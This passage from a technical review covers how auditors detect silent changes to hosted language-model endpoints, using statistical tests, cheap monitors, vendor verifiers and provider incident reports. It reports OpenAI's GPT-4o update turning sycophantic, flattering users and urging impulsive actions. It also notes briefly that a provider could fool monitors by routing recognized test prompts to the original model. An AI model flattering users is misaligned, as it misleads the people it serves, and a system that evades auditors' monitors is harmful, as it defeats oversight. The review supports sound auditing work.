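An auditor can make a claim safer by narrowing it, for example to the outputs that one account received on one day, but a narrow claim is less useful to a regulator who wants a certificate to stay valid until the system changes. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation, in which secure hardware signs each reply together with a record of the configuration that produced it. Attestation requires the provider's cooperation and hardware that companies don't yet use for AI at this scale. Without it, auditors have to infer changes by running statistical tests on the model's replies.

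### Scores that move from day to day

Several groups run the same test every day and report that the scores move. Some movement is inevitable. If an auditor averages $K$ complete runs of a test each day, the variance of the daily average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{daily average}) = \sigma^2_{\text{day}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K}.$$

The variance in a deployed model's daily test results comes from real change from one day to the next and from randomness between runs on the same day. An auditor who runs the test once a day can't separate the two. With at least two runs a day, the auditor can estimate the variance due to randomness and subtract it from the total.

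Scale, a company that builds and evaluates AI agents, reports that the results of identical evaluations of a student assistant chatbot changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It suggests that providers keep adjusting their models and that other users' requests affect how a model processes each query, but it tested neither explanation.

Scale gives no sample sizes or same-day reruns, so readers can't tell how much of the swing is chance. With 100 conversations a day and a 50% pass rate, the difference between two days would have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Judge models assign the scores, so the instability could come from the judges instead of the chatbot.

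Scale cut the variance by at least half by averaging three judges that receive differently worded versions of the same instructions. But averaging three independent errors would cut it by two thirds even if no provider had changed anything. If the judges ran on the same model, a provider's update would probably shift all three scores together, and averaging wouldn't remove that shift. The reduction therefore fits ordinary randomness at least as well as it fits changes by providers.

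*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the judge problem by using tasks with exact answers. It has about 100 everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers, and runs at the same hour each day, though it tests some expensive models less often. In the second half of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places in the ranking. The researchers suggest that models may improve and degrade after release.

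Chance could easily produce those swaps, since the two models averaged 73% and 72%. If each model had a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks and always gave the same result on the rest, a model with a true lead of one point would fall behind on more than a third of days. The largest swings came from two DeepSeek models that can't read images and so were tested on only about a third of the tasks. Scores from fewer tasks are noisier, so we would expect larger swings even if neither model had changed.

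The benchmark also has the same scoring problem as in 2023, because it marks a correct answer as wrong if the model adds any other text. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues say that Anthropic's models often added such text. If a provider made its model's answers slightly wordier, the daily score would fall even if the model's ability had not.

Every three hours from August to October 2025, Tschisgale and Wulff sent `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` the same physics question ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 1 (*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, 2026). They found no upward or downward trend over the three months, but they did find daily and weekly cycles. They say these cycles account for about 20% of the variance in the average scores and may come from changing server load.

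The study's own figures cast doubt on the cycles. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so randomness alone should give averages of ten answers a variance of $0.260^2/10$, or 0.0068. The actual variance, calculated from the strength of the cycles and their reported share of the variance, was about 0.0069, so the time of day and the day of the week could explain almost none of it.

Tschisgale and Wulff identified the cycles by checking about 88 frequencies, each against a threshold that noise would exceed 5% of the time. Noise alone would produce about four apparent cycles, and they found six. Their data look more like evidence that a dated snapshot can stay steady for three months, at least on one question, than evidence of cycles. Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 fingerprints for the same snapshot. The two studies cover different months, but they suggest that a provider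 can vary the configuration a great deal without changing a score much.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller check that ran a GPT-4.1 agent on a physics task over five days, including a weekend. The agent responded faster at the weekend, but its average results stayed relatively stable.

Tschisgale and Wulff propose comparing hosted models with models that researchers run on their own machines. An auditor can use a locally run model as a control by sending it the same prompts each day and grading its outputs with the same judge. If the control's score changes along with the hosted model's, the auditor should check the judge and the test software before blaming the provider.

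## Statistical tests for whether two endpoints serve the same model

Auditors of a hosted model usually see only its replies, so they have to infer a change in the served configuration from a change in the text. Sampling also makes the replies vary, so auditors need to test whether two sets of replies differ by more than sampling alone would produce.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put this question in the form that most later work uses. An endpoint is an address at which one provider serves one model. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that one endpoint gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for another endpoint, or for the same endpoint on a later date. The null hypothesis is that nothing differs:

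$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ in the test.}$$

A false alarm occurs when the test rejects the hypothesis that two endpoints serve the same model even though they do. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%. Power is the chance of an alarm when the endpoints differ, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of outputs.

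A test's power and false-alarm rate both affect how far to trust an alarm. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints have changed, and a test has 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The auditor can expect about 7.7 alarms from the changed endpoints and 4.5 from the unchanged ones, so more than a third of the alarms would be false.

These tests can compare the texts directly, so nobody has to decide which outputs are failures, and differences between graders can't cause an alarm. The text also contains more information than a verdict does.

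### A permutation test by hand

An auditor sends one harmful request four times in March and four times in June, and keeps the first three words of each reply.

| March | June |
|---|---|
| I cannot help | I can't help |
| I cannot help | Sure, here is |
| I cannot help | Sure, here is |
| I can't help | Sure, here is |

Define the similarity of two replies as the number of positions at which they have the same word. Identical replies score 3, the two wordings of the refusal score 2 against each other, and a refusal scores 0 against "Sure, here is". The average similarity is 2.5 between two March replies, 1.5 between two June replies, and 0.5625 between a March reply and a June reply. The test statistic adds the two averages within months and subtracts twice the average between months:

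$$2.5 + 1.5 - 2 \times 0.5625 = 2.875.$$

If the model hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and every way of dividing the eight replies into two groups of four was equally likely. There are 70 such divisions. Four of them, including the real one, give a statistic of at least 2.875. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

If the auditor had collected twice as many replies in the same proportions, only 12 of the 12,870 possible divisions would be as extreme, for a p-value of 0.1%. The larger test has far more power to detect the same difference. With even more data, software tries a random selection of divisions instead of all of them.

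An auditor who kept only the verdicts would have four refusals in March and one in June. Ten of the 70 divisions give a gap that large, so the p-value would be 14%. The text of the replies gives stronger evidence because the March replies resemble each other in wording as well as in verdict.

The permutation test assumes the replies are independent and interchangeable. If all the June replies came from one busy hour, the alarm might reflect batch effects during that hour rather than a lasting change.

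### Matching whole replies

The statistic in the example estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. For a similarity function $k$, with $y$ and $y'$ drawn from $P$ and $z$ and $z'$ from $Q$, it is

$$\text{MMD} = \operatorname{E}[k(y,y')] + \operatorname{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\operatorname{E}[k(y,z)].$$

Gao and colleagues compute this for each prompt and average over the prompts. They compared several similarity functions. Counting only exact duplicates could reveal any difference given enough data, but long replies almost never repeat word for word. With ten replies per prompt, this method detected 4-bit compression only 5% of the time, no more often than chance. Counting matching positions, as in the example, detected it 93% of the time on the same task.

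In their main simulations, 25 prompts each asked a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and the researchers drew ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt. Median power was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). False alarms stayed between 4% and 7%. The median hides large differences between models:

| Model | Power against 4-bit compression | Power against 8-bit compression |
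|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

Rates of 6% and 8% are barely above the false-alarm rate. An auditor who tested a host of Gemma 2 and got no alarm would have learned almost nothing about whether the host had compressed it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a text classifier to the data that Gao's team released and also found that detection depended on the model. The classifier identified compressed copies of Llama 3 70B almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 8B model.

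Collecting more replies can make up for low power. Hosts often return text without its division into tokens, so the auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. In character comparisons, the test's power to detect 8-bit compression of Llama 3 8B rose from 30% with ten replies per prompt to 96% with fifty. The test detected larger changes without extra replies. It almost always detected a different temperature, and it always detected a switch to another model unless both were Llama models.

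In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. They compared it with Meta's published weights, run at two levels of precision, and it failed only if it differed from both. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks.

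Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that Together learned of the results only on publication. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, so a pass doesn't prove that a host runs the published weights at full precision.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods, describes the test as the only check on model identity it covers that a customer can run alone. The test needs reference outputs, which are easy to get for open-weight models. For a closed model, according to the review, the customer can only compare an endpoint's outputs with that endpoint's past outputs. If another company resells access, however, the official endpoint can also serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested three unofficial resellers this way and found that one reseller's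 GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from OpenAI's on competition mathematics and a science test.

### Ranking one reply among many

An auditor with a local copy of the weights can generate reference replies cheaply but pays for each request to the host. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed for this situation. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one reply from the host and 100 from the local copy.

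The local copy then scores every reply. For each token in a reply, the auditor looks up its rank in the local copy's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages over the reply. A high score means that the reply contains tokens the local copy would rarely choose. If $s$ is the score of the host's reply and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the local scores, the reply's percentile is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_j < s\} + U \cdot \#\{j : s_j = s\}\Big),$$

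where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land at any percentile. Over $n$ prompts, the percentiles should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them and measures their distance from perfectly even spacing with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With even spacing, the $i$th smallest percentile would be $(i - 0.5)/n$. The statistic adds up the squared differences between the actual percentiles and these values, plus a small constant, $1/(12n)$.

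If a compressed model chose unlikely tokens more often, for example, too many percentiles would fall near 1.

Zhu and colleagues considered a host that sends only some requests to an altered model, and averaged their test's power over shares from zero to 100%. Average power was 39% to 64% against 4-bit compression of three small models, compared with 21% to 63% for MMD with the same number of requests. It was only 5% to 13% against 8-bit compression. Hidden system prompts that encouraged harmful answers were much easier to detect, with average power of 86% to 90%.

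On live services, the rank test gave an alarm in over 95% of trials for Llama 3.2 3B on Nebius and Novita. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the rank test gave an alarm in 19% of trials and MMD in all of them. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, MMD's alarm rate fell to 21%.

When identical weights ran on two types of GPU, the rank test gave alarms in 6% to 9% of trials and MMD in 8% to 14%, though both should have given alarms in 5%. The excess might come from rounding differences between the GPUs or from slightly miscalibrated tests.

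Replaying replies can be more sensitive. In *DiFR* (2025), an auditor queries an open model at temperature zero and runs the reply through a trusted copy to check whether each token is the one the copy would have chosen. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly using 300 tokens of output.

### Word counts and sentiment

An auditor without reference weights can compare simple features of the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count and positive or negative sentiment. For each feature, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

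$$D = \max_v \left| F_1(v) - F_2(v) \right|.$$

If 40% of March's replies and 55% of June's have at most 100 words, then $D$ is at least 0.15. Unlike an MMD, this result gives the auditor some information about what changed.

Testing more features raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5% level, that chance is about 40%. The usual fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.5%.

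Dima and colleagues measured sensitivity by mixing texts from two OpenAI models in different proportions. Word count did better than most of the more elaborate measures. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it detected a difference of 3 percentage points in the mixture in 97% of comparisons. With 22,000, it detected a difference of 2 percentage points in 84%.

They also added a hidden line to Llama 3's instructions that called it either the saddest or the happiest model ever, and told it to ignore that line. No single book review looked unusual, but the test detected both additions across 3,000 reviews per version. Both additions, even the "happiest" one, made the reviews less positive on average. The study used older models, four of which OpenAI had already retired, and did not monitor a live service.

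### Watching a single token

The tests above need hundreds or thousands of requests, which is too many to repeat every hour on every endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues get more information from each request by using log probabilities. They send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between requests, so they average each token's log probability over several requests. They then use the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods as the statistic in a permutation test.

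To measure sensitivity, they built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered copies of each of five open models. The alterations include fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of the weights, and adding random noise to the weights. They report the AUC, the chance that the statistic is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

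| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with any of the methods. It trains a small set of added weights and changes the model much less.

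The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers, for a little over four months in all, and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an auditor who returned after six months would find that about a third of endpoints had changed. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights don't change. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose endpoints were observed for almost seven years combined. One of those OpenAI endpoints was `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which also showed no trend in Tschisgale and Wulff's physics test.

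Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The live monitor was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, it ignored any shift below 1.0 in average log probability, which corresponds to a 2.7-fold change in a token's probability, so it would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning.

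Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone, using prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to its weights. On a tied prompt, rounding noise makes the model alternate between the two tokens, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie so that it gives only one of them.

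To find tied prompts, the researchers send very short random inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one tied prompt on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They sample five tied prompts 50 times each as a reference, and each later check takes three requests per prompt.

Using several prompts is essential. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token three times in a row. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%.

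On an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the new method found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. An auditor who relied on the model name and didn't read the changelog would have tested the wrong model.

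The method requires a temperature at or near zero and a visible first token, so it can't be used on closed models that no longer accept a temperature setting or on models that hide their reasoning. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also uses single-token answers, but identifies a model by patterns in its answers, such as the numbers it gives most often when asked for a random one.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Smallest change it caught |
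|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions (MMD) | Text and reference outputs | 250 | 4-bit compression on most models, 8-bit on some |
| Ranks | Text and a local copy of the weights | 100 | 4-bit compression, in some trials |
| Text features | Text | 11,000 or more for small changes | A 3-point change in the share of texts from another model |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities of one token | 10 | One step of fine-tuning |
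| Tied prompts | Text at temperature zero | 15, after setup | One step of fine-tuning |

Frequent checks bring back the problem of multiple testing. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly checks would produce about one false alarm a day on an endpoint that never changed. To avoid this, the live studies set very high thresholds or required a change to last several days. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, which accumulate evidence over time and remain valid no matter how often the auditor checks them.

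A provider that recognized the test prompts could defeat any of these methods by sending those prompts to the original model.

### A developer's check on its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a test for companies that host them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had reported unusual benchmark scores, and the company traced a significant share of these to wrong decoding settings. It then found widespread differences between its own API and those of other hosts.

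The Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings. It then runs benchmarks chosen to expose particular faults. For example, long mathematics problems reveal compression errors. Another benchmark measures how often a host's model calls an outside tool when Moonshot's does. The full evaluation takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Kimi plans a public leaderboard of hosts.

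Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to the same models and competes with the hosts it grades. It also uses its own API as the standard, so a host can match Moonshot's score for tool calls but can't beat it.

A low score can come from faults in the serving software rather than the model's weights. In *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the vLLM project's blog, an engineer describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM and sending it the verifier's 4,000 tool-call requests. This setup made only 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 for Moonshot's API. vLLM was dropping a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. Two smaller formatting and parsing faults caused other failures.

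After repairs, the setup made 1,007 successful calls. More than 300 others still failed, often because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with a separate component that restricts the model's choices, but vLLM lacked this component. The verifier compares hosts with Moonshot's whole served configuration, so a host that runs the published weights faithfully can still fall short.

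The repaired setup scored 84% for agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool. vLLM doesn't report how well two runs of Moonshot's own API agree, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining mismatch is due to randomness.

### What an alarm says about an audit finding

The main objection to these tests is that a very sensitive test also detects harmless changes. Suppose all four March replies in the worked example had been "I cannot help" and all four June replies "I can't help". Only 2 of the 70 divisions would be as extreme, giving a p-value of 2.9%. The auditor would correctly conclude that the endpoint had changed, even though every reply was still a refusal.

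This happens on live services too. The missing space on Hugging Face's service caused an alarm in every trial. One of the 37 changes found with log probabilities altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities. Chauvin's team attributes it to a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

Gao and colleagues' data include a more direct check, because they also measured accuracy on 20 programming problems. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the four hosts whose endpoints for that model failed their test:

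| Where the model ran | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | 67% |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | 39% |
| Fireworks | 68% |
| Amazon | 52% |
| Groq | 26% |
| Perplexity | 6% |

An auditor who had only the alarms couldn't have distinguished Fireworks, which matched the full-precision model, from Perplexity, which got almost everything wrong. The size of the MMD helps somewhat, since it explained 39% of the variance in accuracy differences. A host can also pass despite a large difference in accuracy, because the two reference versions differed by 28 points and a host that matched either one would have passed.

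Chauvin and colleagues reply that any systematic change can affect reproducibility, so providers should disclose it whatever its cause. That demand is reasonable, but an auditor still has to measure the failure rate again to learn whether a rate of 12% measured in March holds in June. An alarm is a good reason to do so, and a cheap monitor therefore helps the auditor decide when to spend money on a full audit.

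If the test prompts are harmless, the lack of an alarm is also weak evidence that the behavior a safety audit measures hasn't changed. A provider could replace its biology filter without changing the model's response to the letter "x". *Real Money, Fake Models* similarly warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. Auditors should therefore include some of the audit's own prompts in the monitoring.

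Auditors can also choose a measure closer to the audit's finding. Gao and colleagues note that the similarity function can depend on whether each reply passes an automatic check. The test then responds only to changes in the pass rate. An auditor who used safety verdicts this way would no longer get alarms from changes in wording, but the test would lose power and the grader's errors would again affect the comparison.

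The two auditors who found 24 and 36 failures can't run the MMD test on their existing transcripts. Each collected one reply per prompt, and the test needs at least two per prompt from each audit to measure how much an unchanged endpoint's replies vary. If each auditor had stored ten replies to each of the 200 prompts, they could test whether the replies had changed between audits and then have one grader compare the failure rates. If the test detected a change but the failure rates were nearly equal, that would suggest the change didn't matter for this audit.

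## Incident reports from model providers

When a statistical test raises an alarm, the auditor still doesn't know what changed, and the companies that Chauvin and colleagues asked gave no details. Occasionally, though, so many users complain that a provider investigates and publishes what it changed and when. We can then compare what outsiders believed at the time with the actual cause, which is rarely possible with a closed model.

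### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

| Bug | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from August 5 (fixed September 4, fully deployed by September 18) | Worse answers |
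| Misconfigured chips | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, syntax errors in code |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | The most likely token sometimes dropped out |

The routing bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first, it affected 0.8% of them. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share. It reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

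The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor who sent 200 requests through Vertex AI would have had less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a wrong server even once. If the auditor had sent them directly to Anthropic at the peak, about 32 would have been misrouted.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The share of requests that were misrouted was lower, because a single misrouted message was enough for a user to be counted. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. Some users therefore got many worse answers in a row while others got none.

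The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on irrelevant details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. An auditor who reran a failed prompt and got a good answer would reasonably have blamed output variance.

Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging also hides small faults, since on a test with one request per question, a bug that affects 0.8% of requests lowers the pass rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected answer fails.

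McAllister also attributes the delay to privacy rules, which limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and to the lack of a clear way to connect online complaints with recent infrastructure changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately suspected that day's routine server change. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. Unit tests check code against known correct results, so they don't rely on detecting small changes in noisy scores.

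The Decoder reported that users had speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic said that quality had fallen, but not for those reasons.

In *Model output quality* (2025), a September 9 entry on its status page, Anthropic listed two bugs and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It published the full account, including the dates of the Opus 4.1 fault, on September 17. Anyone who checked the status page about an Opus 4.1 complaint between those dates would have found no confirmed fault to explain it.

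### Three changes to Claude Code

The second incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On April 23, 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which describes three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
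| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of the changes affected the API. Anthropic announced the first in a message inside the product, so it wasn't hidden, though most users then kept the new default.

The caching bug came from a change meant to make resuming an old session faster and cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's past reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. As the model lost more of this record, users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

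Given these dates, a user could have been affected by one change on March 20, two on April 1, none on April 12 and a different one on April 18. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It started investigating in early March, but the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems.

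Part of the reason is that many Anthropic employees were running test builds of Claude Code instead of the public build. The caching bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

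This was a controlled experiment, unlike most of the evidence about the incident. But Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or how many other evaluations showed no drop, so chance could explain the result. The drop appeared in both models, which makes that less likely.

A drop of that size is easy to miss when each version is run only once. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which gives the difference between two single runs a standard error of about 2.1 points. If Anthropic's 3% means 3 percentage points, detecting the drop 80% of the time with that much noise would take about four runs of each version.

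The public heard about these causes late. On April 16, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had answered questions about the complaints by pointing to a March 6 post on the effort setting. Anthropic had already fixed the caching bug on April 10. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some customers felt "gaslit".

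Outside measurements could mislead people too. On April 12, the company behind the BridgeBench benchmark announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. Claude Code did get worse that spring, but this comparison was poor evidence of it.

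### The Laurenzo analysis

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, provided the most detailed outside evidence in a complaint filed on GitHub on April 2. The analysis behind the complaint, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. The logs belonged to one developer, Ben Vanik, who had Claude write the analysis.

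Its main measure is how many files the model read for each edit it made.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

The analysis and Anthropic's account both say that Claude Code performed worse in March, and both connect this with less reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* also says that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes. The dates don't support this stronger claim, because the logs end two weeks before the brevity instruction and include only the first week of the caching bug.

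The remaining explanation, the lower default effort setting, doesn't fit the evidence well either. The model had already dropped to about three reads per edit in the second half of February, before Anthropic changed the default. The estimated length of its reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February and changed little afterwards. The report's author also said on Hacker News that the poor results came with effort set to maximum, in which case the default wouldn't have applied.

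Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posted in the same discussion under the username bcherny, named a change that fits the timing better. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic's April account doesn't list this change among the causes. The author replied that this feature was switched off too, at least during the worst month. The launch is also a complication, because some of the early logs may come from an older model.

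Cherny also objected that the analysis blamed a setting that only hides the reasoning from view. The analysis had partly allowed for this by showing that the length of the signature attached to each block of reasoning was closely correlated with the length of the reasoning itself (0.97) where both were visible. Outsiders can't check whether this correlation still held once the reasoning was hidden.

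The logs have other weaknesses as evidence about the cause:

- The developer's workload changed. In February, one to three sessions ran at once. By early March, there were five to ten or more, across ten projects.
- The baseline is short and unstable. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 5.2 in the third, all before the supposed decline.
- A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the developer built its phrase list from incidents in the bad period, so the contrast is partly built in.

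After March 8, the estimated reasoning was longer during US working hours than off-peak, which contradicts the simplest version of the analysis's theory that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. The logs are good evidence that this developer's sessions changed, but they do little to show why. Running a fixed set of tasks through Claude Code and the API on the same day, with the same model and effort, would have been more informative. Since the API was unaffected, a difference in results would have suggested that the cause was in Claude Code rather than the model.

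### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI's incident came from retraining the model, not from a fault in serving it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the same model name had referred to at least three configurations: the old model, the new model, and the new model with an amended prompt.

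OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the later post, it says it had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but calls this an early assessment.

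Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they weren't specifically looking for sycophancy, and no evaluation required for launch measured it. OpenAI decided to launch based on the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and a measure based on their approval can rise as the model becomes more sycophantic. The testers applied a different standard, and their disagreement with the metrics was a clue to what the metrics left out. An auditor who averages out every such disagreement as grader noise would lose that information.

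OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

### Different systems on the same day

In each of these incidents, some users got an altered system while others didn't. Two observers could therefore use the same model name on the same day and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

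Suppose a share $f$ of accounts gets the altered configuration and no account switches between configurations. The chance that exactly one of two auditors gets the altered configuration is $2f(1-f)$. That is 27% when $f$ is 16%, the peak share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, and 50% when a rollout has reached half of accounts.

Within one account, the altered configuration acts like an offset. If it fails $d$ points more often, and the auditor spreads the work evenly over $a$ independently assigned accounts, the rollout adds a standard deviation of

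$$d\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{a}}$$

to the auditor's score. With $d$ at 10 points, $f$ at 16% and a single account, that is 3.7 points, which is more than the 2.5-point standard error from 200 outputs. Four accounts halve it. If the provider instead assigned every request at random, both auditors would meet roughly the same mixture, and much of the problem would average out.

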